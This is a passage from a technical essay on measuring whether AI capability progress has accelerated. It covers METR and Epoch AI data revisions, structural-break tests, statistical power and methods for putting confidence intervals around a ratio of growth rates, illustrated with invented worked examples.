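METR's revision lowered the estimates for early models and raised those for later ones, which makes the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but the number of doublings a year rose by 26%. Part of the change in doubling time may come from the choice of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33.

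The new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval, but this is weak reassurance, as METR points out. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the old tasks are still in the suite, so the two estimates should differ by less than the interval allows. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and reflect a slightly different trend. A change of test alone can therefore alter the growth rate by a quarter.

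The second revision, in March 2026, removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves from METR's fitting program. The penalty had made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, exaggerating growth. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

If such a fix cut only the last value by 20% in the hypothetical series that went from one hour to 16 in a year, that value would fall to 12.8 hours. This would remove 0.32 doublings, since log₂ 0.8 = −0.32. The series would then have 3.68 doublings instead of four, and the doubling time would rise from 3 months to 3.3. Against a baseline of one doubling every seven months, the slope ratio would fall from 2.3 to 2.1. With a least-squares line through five evenly spaced models, the doubling time would rise slightly less, to 3.2 months. A 20% cut in every value would leave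 the doubling time at three months.

METR changed its tests again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgment. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on judgment than on coding. In one task they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Longer tasks can raise the test's ceiling, but adding more judgment tasks may also change the measured time horizon of the same model. An analyst who joins the November values to the earlier ones has to separate that effect from progress.

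The ECI changes because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when it adds models. A new result can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the scores of older models that were tested on it.

These revisions have been small so far. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and o1 scored 142.3 in an earlier edition of the index, compared with 126.2 and 142.7 in the September 2026 edition. Both rose by 0.4, so the gain between them is unchanged. But GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so the gain from o1 to GPT-5 shrank from 7.7 points to 7.3. Calculated from these three models alone, the slope ratio between the two periods falls from about 1.3 to 1.2.

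### Working with several versions of the data

To deal with revisions, researchers should keep every version of the data. Economists call a dataset as it stood on a given date a vintage. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark assembled vintages of American economic statistics at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. These let researchers check whether published findings held up on both the figures available at the time and later ones. For AI measures, a vintage should include the scores, the download date, the versions of the tests and the analysis code, and the rule for handling cheating.

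The analyst then runs the same code on each vintage twice, first with only the models that appear in every vintage and then with the new models added. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of revised scores from that of new models. The report should give the slope ratio from every vintage, because the confidence interval from any single vintage leaves out the variation between them. If the ratio is 1.9 in one vintage and 1.5 in the next, an interval based on the latest data alone is too narrow.

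When a new test replaces an old one, the analyst should splice the two series only where they overlap, using models tested on both. On a logarithmic scale, the analyst shifts the old series by the average gap between those models' old and new scores. The same rule applies when a survey question, such as the one the US Census Bureau asks firms about AI, is reworded.

METR's long series shows how mixing old and revised estimates can distort a trend. Time Horizon 1.1 has no values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR joined their old horizons to the new ones without an adjustment. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. The revision had lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 models just after the join by an average of 0.9 doublings, so growth now looks slower before GPT-4 and faster after it. Lowering the three oldest horizons by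 the same amount would roughly halve them.

However, the gap between the two suites is negative for GPT-4 and positive for GPT-5, so no single adjustment can reconcile them. The analyst should therefore report the slope from each suite separately.

Past revisions can also indicate how far to trust the newest score. In a 1986 article on American national output, Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro distinguished revisions that add news from revisions that remove noise. If the first estimate already makes the best use of the available information, later revisions reflect news, and their direction is unpredictable. If the first estimate is the truth plus random error, revisions remove that noise, so unusually high first estimates tend to be revised down. A negative correlation between revisions and first estimates therefore suggests noise, while no correlation suggests news. Mankiw and Shapiro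 found that the output revisions were mostly news.

The distinction determines how to interpret a new model's score when it is far from the trend. Suppose a model's first score is six points above trend. If revisions reflect news, the best estimate of its lead is still six points. If revisions remove noise, and true departures from trend vary as much as measurement errors, the best estimate is three points.

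METR changed its tasks when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which changed what it was measuring. The resulting revisions fit neither noise nor news. Low horizons fell and high ones rose, whereas noise would have done the opposite and news would have shown no pattern. The March correction was not news either, since anyone who knew about the penalty could have predicted which horizons it inflated. The noise test works best when the tasks and method stay the same and only new attempts or results are added.

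## Testing whether the slope has changed

After fixing a series and a data vintage, the analyst can test whether growth sped up. The simplest test compares the fit of one straight line with that of two. More demanding tests allow for a breakpoint that the analyst found in the same data, or for growth that follows a smooth curve.

### A breakpoint fixed beforehand

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, is for a breakpoint that the analyst chose before looking at the scores. The analyst fits one line through all n points, then separate lines before and after the breakpoint. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more freedom, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would usually produce. If S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line and S₂ the sum around the two lines, the test statistic is

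F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − m)],

where m is the number of parameters in the larger model and k is how many more it has than the smaller one. Two separate lines have four parameters and a single line has two, so m = 4 and k = 2.

In an invented example, 12 models give S₁ = 45 and S₂ = 20, so F is 12.5/2.5, or 5.0. If growth never changed and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 4.46 in only 5% of datasets. The break is therefore significant at the 5% level.

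A jump in level can produce this result even if the slope stayed the same. To test the slope alone, the analyst allows a jump in both models and compares one that has the same slope before and after the jump with one whose slopes can differ. This test needs more data because the analyst must also estimate the jump.

Many analyses of AI progress use two joined lines instead:

y = a + bt + d(t − T)₊,

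where T is the breakpoint and (t − T)₊ is zero before T and t − T afterwards. The slope goes from b to b + d, so the slope ratio is 1 + d/b, and the test is whether d differs from zero. This version has no room for a jump, so a real jump can show up as a steeper slope or an earlier breakpoint.

### A breakpoint found in the data

Analysts often choose the breakpoint after seeing the plot, or have a program try every date and keep the best one. The test's usual critical value is then too low, because even a series with constant growth has random bends, and the search picks out the largest. In *segmented*, a paper on software for fitting joined lines, Muggeo (2008) reports that ordinary tests in this situation give false positives about three to five times as often as they should, so a nominal error rate of 5% is really 15–25%. An analyst who notices a bend in April 2024 and then runs a Chow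 test for that date has the same problem, because they found the date by searching the plot.

Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives thresholds for the largest statistic across all candidate dates. Searching the middle 70% of the series raises the 5% threshold for k × F from 5.99 to 11.72 with two extra parameters, and from 3.84 to 8.68 with one. In the invented example, which has two extra parameters, k × F is 10, so it exceeds the 5% threshold only if the analyst chose the break date in advance rather than finding it by search.

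The Davies test, which Muggeo's software includes, is designed for joined lines. The analyst picks between five and ten candidate dates and, at each one, divides the estimated change in slope by its standard error. If M is the largest of these values and V is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values, the p-value for faster growth is at most about

Φ(−M) + V · e^(−M²/2) / √(8π).

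Suppose five dates give 0.8, 1.6, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.1, so M is 2.2 and V is 2.5. Taken alone, the best date has a p-value of 0.014, but the Davies formula gives 0.058. The formula gives an upper bound on the p-value, so it is slightly cautious. However, Muggeo warns in the manual page for *davies.test* that one version of the function uses an approximation that gives smaller p-values in small samples.

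Small samples are a problem for Andrews's thresholds too. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of econometrics lectures, tests for a break in a seven-parameter model of American GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Large-sample theory gives a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then simulates many series with no break, finds the largest test statistic in each, and compares the statistic from the real data with these. This raises the p-value to 0.106, so the break is no longer significant. He had about 200 observations, whereas a record series for AI usually has 10 to 20.

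O'Reilly and Whelan's *Testing Parameter Stability* (2005) finds that Andrews's thresholds also perform poorly when some observations have larger errors than others, and it too recommends simulation. ECI scores have unequal errors, since GPT-4's 90% interval is about nine points wide and Claude Fable 5's is about six. For AI series, the analyst should simulate constant growth with the real release dates and realistic errors, run the whole search for a break on each simulated series, and count how often it finds one as large as the break in the real data.

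*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about experiments with that of human experts, uses a search of this kind. It tries every release date with at least three models on each side, fits a separate line to each side, and keeps the date with the largest F-statistic. It finds a break at GPT-5.2 in one of its measures. It then chooses the date afresh in each of 1,000 bootstrap rounds, so its interval for the later growth rate reflects the uncertainty about when the break happened. This is good practice, but it does not correct the F-statistic for the search. Three models are also very few, since fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom.

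Searches for a change in slope leave out both ends of the series because a line through one or two points is meaningless. They are therefore weakest for the most recent months, which are usually the most interesting. McCracken, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that tests for a jump near the end of a series sometimes need large samples to have a reasonable chance of detecting one.

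### Why successive records are not independent

All these thresholds assume that one model's distance from the trend is independent of the next model's, which isn't true in a series of records. A lucky score raises the score needed to set the next record. This excludes slightly weaker models, so the next point tends to be high as well. Successive models from one company also share data and methods, and all the models share the same tests. These links produce runs of points above the trend line and runs below it, which can look like a change of slope.

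Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step. The true standard error of a slope fitted to eight evenly spaced models is then about 30% higher than the usual formula gives. Hansen's simulation method does not fix this, because it also assumes independent errors. The analyst has to build the correlation into the simulated series, but 15 points are too few to estimate that correlation well.

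### How large a change a short series can reveal

A test that finds no change is informative only if it would probably have found one. If s is the typical scatter of scores around the line, the standard error of a slope is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

Suppose scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 index points. Eight evenly spaced models over one year then give a baseline slope with a standard error of 1.6 points a year. Four models over the next six months give a slope with a standard error of 4.0, which is too imprecise to tell growth of 15 points a year from growth of 20. The table shows the chance of a significant result at the 5% level for a breakpoint fixed in advance.

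| Later period | Standard error of the later slope | Standard error of the change | Chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 20 | Chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models over 6 months | 4.0 | 4.3 | 21% | 93% |
| 8 models over 12 months | 1.6 | 2.3 | 59% | over 99% |
| 16 models over 24 months | 0.6 | 1.7 | 82% | over 99% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume independent errors and a known amount of scatter. If the analyst searched for the breakpoint and used Andrews's threshold, the chances in the first row would fall to roughly 4% and 70%. Doubling the scatter to three points would cut the 59% in the second row to 19%.

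Six months of data are therefore enough to detect a doubling of the slope, but not a rise of a third. A much larger change would show up sooner. The threshold in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is five times the trend for three months, which would mean growth of 75 points a year if the trend is 15. Even with only three models in those months, the increase in slope would be about seven times its standard error.

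*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested detection on simulated benchmark scores. Its method fits two joined lines, estimates the breakpoint, and reports an acceleration when the ratio of the slopes exceeds a set value. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months if every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long at four times the baseline noise as at half the baseline.

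The same rule also gave false alarms on simulated data with no acceleration, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the rule detected every real acceleration, 28% of its alarms would be false if half of the periods tested contained one, and 60% would be false if only one in five did. The paper recommends the rule for flagging periods for further study.

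### Curves and penalties for complexity

A test for curvature needs no breakpoint. The analyst fits y = a + bt + ct² and tests whether c is greater than zero. The growth rate is b + 2ct, so a positive c means it keeps rising. The test adds only one parameter and doesn't search over dates, so the ordinary significance threshold applies if the errors are independent.

However, a significant c does not establish that growth follows a curve. Suppose an index grows by 8 points a year for two years and by 15 for the next two, with no noise. The growth rate of a fitted quadratic climbs from about 5 points a year at the start to 18 at the end. Extending the quadratic for another year gives a rate of 21, when the true rate is still 15.

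A single line through the same invented series has an R² of 0.98, so it accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores, even though the growth rate nearly doubled. R² is therefore a poor test for acceleration. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes an alternative to exponential growth, reports that METR's line through 15 record-setting models also had an R² of 0.98, and that METR took this as strong evidence of an exponential trend. An R² that high is strong evidence of growth, but it could have occurred even if the growth rate had changed a lot.

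Information criteria compare models with different numbers of parameters by adding a penalty for each one. The two common ones are

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2p and BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n,

where S is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of parameters. Lower is better. BIC has the larger penalty once there are eight or more points. Both count a breakpoint as one parameter, although a search over thousands of dates gives the fit more freedom than that suggests. Muggeo recommends the Davies test for deciding whether a breakpoint exists, and BIC for deciding how many there are.

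### Epoch AI's first study

Epoch AI used joined lines and information criteria in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It extended the ECI back to December 2021 by accepting older models with as few as three benchmark results, which gave 149 models up to December 2025, 17 of which had set records. It tried 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, fitted two joined lines for each, and kept the breakpoint with the smallest squared error.

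The best-fitting date for a change in slope was 8 April 2024. Growth rose from 8.3 ECI points per year before that date to 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. The same method applied to METR's time horizons found a break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. Epoch AI used METR's original task suite for the METR analysis, before the January 2026 revision made growth since 2023 look faster.

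| Model of the ECI records | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converts the difference in AIC into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of two lines, and the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7. Both figures are too high if the penalties for extra parameters are too small for 17 data points. The usual small-sample correction to AIC reduces the evidence ratio to about 4.

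The AIC values imply that the second slope reduced the sum of squared errors by about 42%, which gives a test statistic of about 10. If the breakpoint had been chosen in advance, the statistic would only have to exceed 4.6 to be significant at the 5% level. Andrews's stricter threshold, which allows for a search over the middle 80% of the dates, is 9.1 at the 5% level and 12.6 at the 1% level. The break is therefore significant at 5% but not at 1%, though the threshold is only a rough guide for 17 points whose errors are unlikely to be independent.

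Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times. Two lines fit better than one in 90% of the resampled datasets by AIC and in about 80% by BIC. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but it doesn't give the false-positive rate, because if the original scores bend by chance, the resampled datasets will usually bend too. Estimating that rate requires data simulated from a trend with no break.

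The estimated date of 8 April is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also advises caution with scores from before 2023, many of which have very wide intervals, but says that excluding them does not substantially change its conclusions. The study compared two joined lines only with a single line, so it could not distinguish an abrupt change in slope from a gradual one.

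### Predicting later models from earlier ones

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves by how well they predict models not used to fit them. A flexible curve can always bend to fit old data, but the bend improves predictions of new data only if the trend really changed.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
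| Piecewise line | One line, or two if BIC prefers them | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Goes to infinity at date t₀ |

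The study used expanding windows. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, predicted the later scores, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated this. The first cutoffs were January 2024 for METR's time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for an index of mathematics problems, and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizons before fitting the curves. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the six months after each cutoff.

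Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single line from 2023 onward would give. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than the other models and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no sign of acceleration, and a single line predicted it best.

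To test how firm the rankings were, Epoch AI repeatedly left out one observation or one block of days. It counted a curve among the best if the curve beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. For each individual measure, several curves with rising growth rates also did well. The study is therefore much better evidence that growth sped up than for any particular curve, and two curves that agree over six months can differ greatly over three years.

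Testing forecasts on later data doesn't remove all hindsight. Epoch AI split the models into two groups in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had pulled ahead. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have used that split, because the first reasoning models came out three months later. The forecasts also overlap, so one unusually strong model affects the forecast errors at many cutoffs.

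WeirdML has too little early data to rule out a change, and the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### How the start date moves the answer

An analyst can also look for acceleration by fitting one line to all the data and another to recent data only. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three start dates.

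| Models released from | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Doublings a year, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 |

The first row for the revised suite uses the original estimates for the three oldest models, which METR did not retest. On the revised suite, growth since 2023 is 1.5 times as fast as growth since 2019, and growth since 2024 is 2.2 times as fast. Neither figure is a proper slope ratio, because the periods overlap. The line from 2019 includes all the recent models, which makes it steeper and the change look smaller than it would between separate periods.

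The start date can also exaggerate the change. GPT-4 was well ahead of earlier models in March 2023, and then progress nearly stopped for a year. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes, compared with 3.5 for the original. On the ECI, the best score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024. The slope of a line that starts at the end of this lull reflects the recovery from it as well as any lasting change.

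More recent ECI scores are just as sensitive to the choice of split date. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the record rose by 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5 and by 14.9 a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, a ratio of 1.0. If the split comes two months later, at GPT-5 Pro, the rates are 12.8 and 18.2, and the ratio is 1.4. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, so the later split moves two months of slow growth from the second period to the first.

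Later data have not changed METR's long-run figures much. A chart by the writer Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

### Explanations for the speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. It notes that within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models wrote out long chains of reasoning and used more computation to answer each question. Because these changes happened together, a trend line cannot separate their effects.

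The dates fit this explanation imperfectly. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break that Epoch AI found in the ECI. One possible reason is that the fitted lines must meet at the break, so they cannot show a sudden jump. If reasoning models raised the index by three points at once, and the slope also rose by about seven points a year, the steeper line would have to start five months early, in April, to be three points above the old trend by September.

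But progress also sped up among models without long reasoning. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, their best score rose by 1.3 points a year from March 2023 to April 2024, and by 11 points a year from then until February 2025. Epoch AI's average of 6 points a year for these models doesn't show this change. Part of the change is recovery from the lull after GPT-4. The rest suggests that better training was already helping these models, so reasoning models probably account for only part of the overall speed-up.

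Another explanation is that the tests changed. As Lewis argued, new benchmarks and the mix of tasks in METR's suite could have made both measures speed up in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty was flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, which could also have inflated the growth in time horizons.

The flat range may have exaggerated the speed-up in 2024, but it does not explain why time horizons kept growing fast in 2025, after models had passed it. METR's revised estimates put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes nine months later, which is one doubling every 113 days. If the March 2026 correction lowered only the second estimate, and by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 130 days. Both are much shorter than the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

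A third possibility is that the speed-up was real but temporary. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it quickly at first. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute, and progress may return to its earlier rate. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave models two years ahead of the old trend, but the gap would stop widening once the earlier rate resumed.

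The ECI showed no such slowdown by June 2026. Its record had risen along a roughly straight line since September 2024. This is evidence that the gain was not already fading, although a slowdown later in 2026 or in 2027 would still fit the argument. It is also evidence that the growth rate did not keep climbing after the first speed-up, but the power calculations above show that a moderate increase in the last few months could easily have gone undetected.

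## Putting an interval around a ratio of growth rates

A test for a change of slope shows whether growth sped up. To say by how much, the analyst needs the slope ratio and an interval around it.

This section uses one invented example. An index grew by 15 points a year in the baseline period and by 29 points a year afterwards. The two slopes have standard errors of 1.5 and 4, and their errors are independent. The slope ratio is 29/15, or 1.93.

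### Why the errors are lopsided

Suppose the later slope is exactly 29, so only the baseline is uncertain. If the true baseline is 12, two standard errors below the estimate, the ratio is 2.42, which is 0.48 above the estimated ratio of 1.93. If the true baseline is 18, two standard errors above the estimate, the ratio is 1.61, which is 0.32 below. Equal errors in the baseline therefore change the ratio by unequal amounts, giving it a longer tail on the high side.

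*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) notes that the ratio of two estimates with normally distributed errors has no expected value. The denominator occasionally lands very close to zero, and the resulting ratios are so large that the average of many simulated ratios never converges. The median and other percentiles do exist, so analysts should use those instead of the mean and standard deviation.

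Dividing the endpoints of the two slopes' 95% intervals gives the wrong interval for their ratio. The intervals are 12.1 to 17.9 for the baseline and 21.2 to 36.8 for the later slope. Dividing opposite ends gives 1.18 to 3.05, which is too wide because independent errors rarely reach opposite extremes together. That interval would contain the true ratio about 99% of the time. Dividing low end by low end and high end by high end gives 1.75 to 2.05, which is far too narrow.

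### The log method

Logarithms turn the ratio into a difference, ln b₂ − ln b₁, where b₁ is the baseline slope and b₂ the later one. A small error e in a slope b changes ln b by about e/b. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors, the variance of the log ratio R is therefore about

Var(ln R) ≈ (s₁/b₁)² + (s₂/b₂)².

Statisticians call this kind of approximation the delta method. In the example the relative errors are 10% and 13.8%, so the log ratio has a standard error of 0.170. The 95% interval is 1.93 × e^(±1.96 × 0.170), or 1.38 to 2.70.

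Better data would help most with the later slope, which contributes about two-thirds of the variance in the formula. Even if the baseline were known exactly, the interval would only narrow to between 1.48 and 2.53.

The approximation works well when the baseline is many standard errors above zero, and gets worse as the baseline's relative error grows. It cannot be computed if a slope is zero or negative, because the logarithm is undefined. A slope just above zero is more dangerous, because the formula still produces a finite interval that looks normal.

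### Fieller's method

The statistician Fieller developed a method between the 1930s and the 1950s that avoids dividing by an uncertain number. It tests every possible ratio r in turn. If r is the true ratio, b₂ − r·b₁ should be zero apart from error, so the analyst keeps r if

(b₂ − r·b₁)² ≤ q²(s₂² + r²s₁²),

where q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Rearranging gives a quadratic in r:

(b₁² − q²s₁²)r² − 2b₁b₂r + (b₂² − q²s₂²) ≤ 0.

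In the example, the inequality is 216.4r² − 870r + 779.5 ≤ 0, which holds for ratios from 1.35 to 2.67. This interval is close to the log interval because the baseline growth rate is ten standard errors above zero.

The method has exactly 95% coverage if the errors are normal and q accounts for uncertainty in their estimated size. With few models, q should come from Student's t distribution. Fitting a separate line to each period, with 12 models in total and the same scatter in both periods, would leave eight degrees of freedom. Then q would be 2.31, and the interval would widen to 1.25–2.83.

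Von Luxburg and Franz give a geometric version, with the baseline slope on the horizontal axis and the later slope on the vertical axis. The estimate is the point (15, 29), and the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An ellipse drawn around the point extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse have slopes of 1.35 and 2.67.

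### The bootstrap and the Bayesian posterior

A bootstrap resamples the models many times, refits both slopes each time, and divides them. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting ratios. In the example, drawing the two slopes from normal distributions gives 1.35 to 2.67. This matches Fieller's interval because the equation for those percentiles is the same as Fieller's when the baseline slope is practically never negative.

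The bootstrap needs enough models in each period. If the baseline has only five, some resamples will contain just two or three different models, and their slopes can be extreme. Analysts sometimes discard resamples that fail to produce a usable fit, but these are usually the noisiest ones, so the resulting interval is too narrow.

If the analyst resamples all the models and then rebuilds the series of records, each resample leaves out about 37% of the models, so the new frontier can be lower than the original but never higher. The gap is larger in periods with few strong models, because no close runner-up can replace a missing record, and this unevenness can bias the slopes.

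A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, or how plausible different values were beforehand. With a flat prior on each slope, the 95% interval is again 1.35 to 2.67, but it can now be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true ratio. A more sceptical analyst might use a prior centred on no change, with 95% of its probability between half and double the old growth rate. Combining this prior with the log method's estimate lowers the estimated ratio to 1.71, with an interval of 1.26 to 2.31.

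The prior is useful when it reflects real knowledge, such as the growth rates of other developers. But when the data are weak, the prior can determine most of the answer, so the analyst should show the result under at least two priors.

### When the baseline could be zero

If the baseline's standard error rises from 1.5 to 8 and everything else stays the same, 1.96 standard errors is 15.7, which is larger than the baseline of 15. The 95% interval for growth in the earlier period therefore includes zero. The estimated ratio is still 1.93, but the methods no longer give similar intervals for it.

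| Method | Baseline standard error of 1.5 | Baseline standard error of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Log method | 1.38 to 2.70 | 0.66 to 5.69 |
| Fieller | 1.35 to 2.67 | Above 0.88, or below −42.6 |
| Bootstrap, with simulated slopes | 1.35 to 2.67 | −5.3 to 13.0 |
| Bayesian, flat priors, baseline above zero | 1.35 to 2.67 | 0.87 to 13.3 |

The Fieller set is unbounded. It includes every ratio from 0.88 upward, so the later growth rate may have been slightly lower than the earlier one, twice as high or fifty times as high. It also includes ratios below −42.6, which correspond to an index that was falling very slowly before it began to rise. An analyst with good outside reasons to believe that the earlier growth rate was positive can drop these negative ratios.

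On the geometric plot, the ellipse now crosses the vertical axis, where the baseline slope is zero and the ratio is infinite. If the ellipse also contains the origin, every ratio is possible. This would happen if the later slope were 10 with a standard error of 20, because neither slope would then be distinguishable from zero.

The upper limits of the finite intervals in the last column come from the method or the prior. Suppose true later growth is 29 and true baseline growth is 0.1, so the ratio is 290. With a standard error of 8, the estimated baseline could easily be 10 or 15, and none of those finite intervals would come near 290. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that any method that always gives bounded sets can fall short of its stated coverage by an arbitrarily large amount.

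Fieller's 95% coverage is also an average over all datasets. Confidence sets that contain every ratio always include the true one, so the other sets must include it slightly less than 95% of the time. An analyst who publishes only finite intervals will therefore overstate their reliability.

Inverting the ratio can make an unbounded set easier to understand. Baseline growth divided by later growth is 0.52, with a Fieller interval of −0.02 to 1.14. The old growth rate was therefore between about zero and slightly more than the new one. This interval contains the same information as the unbounded set, but the uncertain slope is now in the numerator.

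### When both slopes come from one fit

The formulas so far assume that the errors in the two slopes are independent, but they aren't when the lines have to meet at a breakpoint. If the fit puts the join too high, the first line is too steep and the second is too shallow. The errors therefore tend to have opposite signs, which pushes the ratio further from the truth than independent errors would.

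If s₁₂ is the covariance of the two slope errors, the formulas become

Var(ln R) ≈ (s₁/b₁)² + (s₂/b₂)² − 2s₁₂/(b₁b₂)

and

(b₂ − r·b₁)² ≤ q²(s₂² − 2r·s₁₂ + r²s₁²).

Many programs report the first slope b and the change in slope d instead of two slopes. In that case s₁₂ is the variance of b plus the covariance of b and d.

With many evenly spaced models and two equally long periods, the correlation between the slope errors is −0.6. In the example, this makes the covariance −0.6 × 1.5 × 4, or −3.6. Including it widens the Fieller interval from 1.35–2.67 to 1.24–2.91, and the log interval from 1.38–2.70 to 1.27–2.94.

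Ignoring covariance can also make an interval too wide. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated monthly changes in AI prices by subtracting one month's coefficient from the next. The coefficients were strongly positively correlated, so most of their error cancelled. Ignoring the covariance made the typical standard error 7.6 times too large, and some of the resulting intervals implied negative prices.

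These formulas also treat the breakpoint as known. If the analyst estimated it, the variance of the log ratio is roughly its average variance with the date fixed plus its variance across plausible dates. Suppose three equally plausible dates give ratios of 1.70, 1.93 and 2.20, each with the original standard error of 0.170 on the log scale. The interval widens from 1.38–2.70 to about 1.31–2.86, even without the covariance.

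Epoch AI dealt with both problems in its first study of the ECI by searching for the breakpoint again in every bootstrap resample. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the first slope and 13 to 18 for the second. The second slope was 1.85 times the first, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. Treating the two slopes as independent would give about 1.3 to 2.6, which is too low at the upper end. Dividing opposite ends of the slope intervals gives 1.2 to 3.0, close to the bootstrap result. This works here because the errors in the two slopes were apparently strongly negatively correlated, which an analyst cannot know from the separate intervals.

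### The choice of baseline

None of these methods covers uncertainty about which earlier models to use as the comparison. Epoch AI's two analyses of the ECI give similar recent growth rates but different baselines.

| Comparison | Baseline, points a year | Later rate, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |

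Epoch AI's second analysis rounds the rates to 6 and 14 in its text, which gives a ratio of 2.3, while the unrounded trend lines give 2.2. The later rate was lower than in the first analysis, so the ratio rose only because the baseline rate was also lower. With the later rate held at 14.2, switching from the first baseline to the second raises the ratio from 1.7 to 2.2.

The first baseline goes back to December 2021 and includes the rapid progress before GPT-4. The second starts with GPT-4, just before the year in which the best score barely moved, and continues to February 2025. It overlaps with the reasoning trend by about five months, so the result compares two kinds of model rather than two periods. Both baselines are reasonable, but the first is suited to measuring change in the overall frontier, and the second to measuring how much faster reasoning models improved than the models they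 replaced.

The two baselines differ by 1.9 points a year. The first baseline's bootstrap interval implies a standard error of about 1.5, so the choice of models shifts the baseline by slightly more than one standard error. More data would reduce the sampling noise but would not settle which models to use. That choice also moves the estimated ratio from one side of 2 to the other, which matters for a threshold such as Anthropic's.

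An analyst could get a much larger ratio by using only the lull after GPT-4, when the best score rose by 1.3 points a year. Dividing 14.2 by this gives a ratio of about 11. But that growth rate has a standard error of about 3, calculated from the intervals of the scores at the start and end of the lull, treated as independent. Leaving aside negative values, the Fieller set for the ratio starts at about 1.9 and has no upper limit. The estimate of 11 is therefore too imprecise to be very informative, and it also depends on the analyst having picked the slowest year on record.

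The remedy is to name the baseline next to the ratio, choose it for a reason unrelated to its growth rate, and also report the ratio under any other reasonable baseline. These ratios may also change when the data are next updated. Both analyses predate a report on moving the ECI to a Bayesian model, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists with the date 4 November 2026.

### When to report a difference

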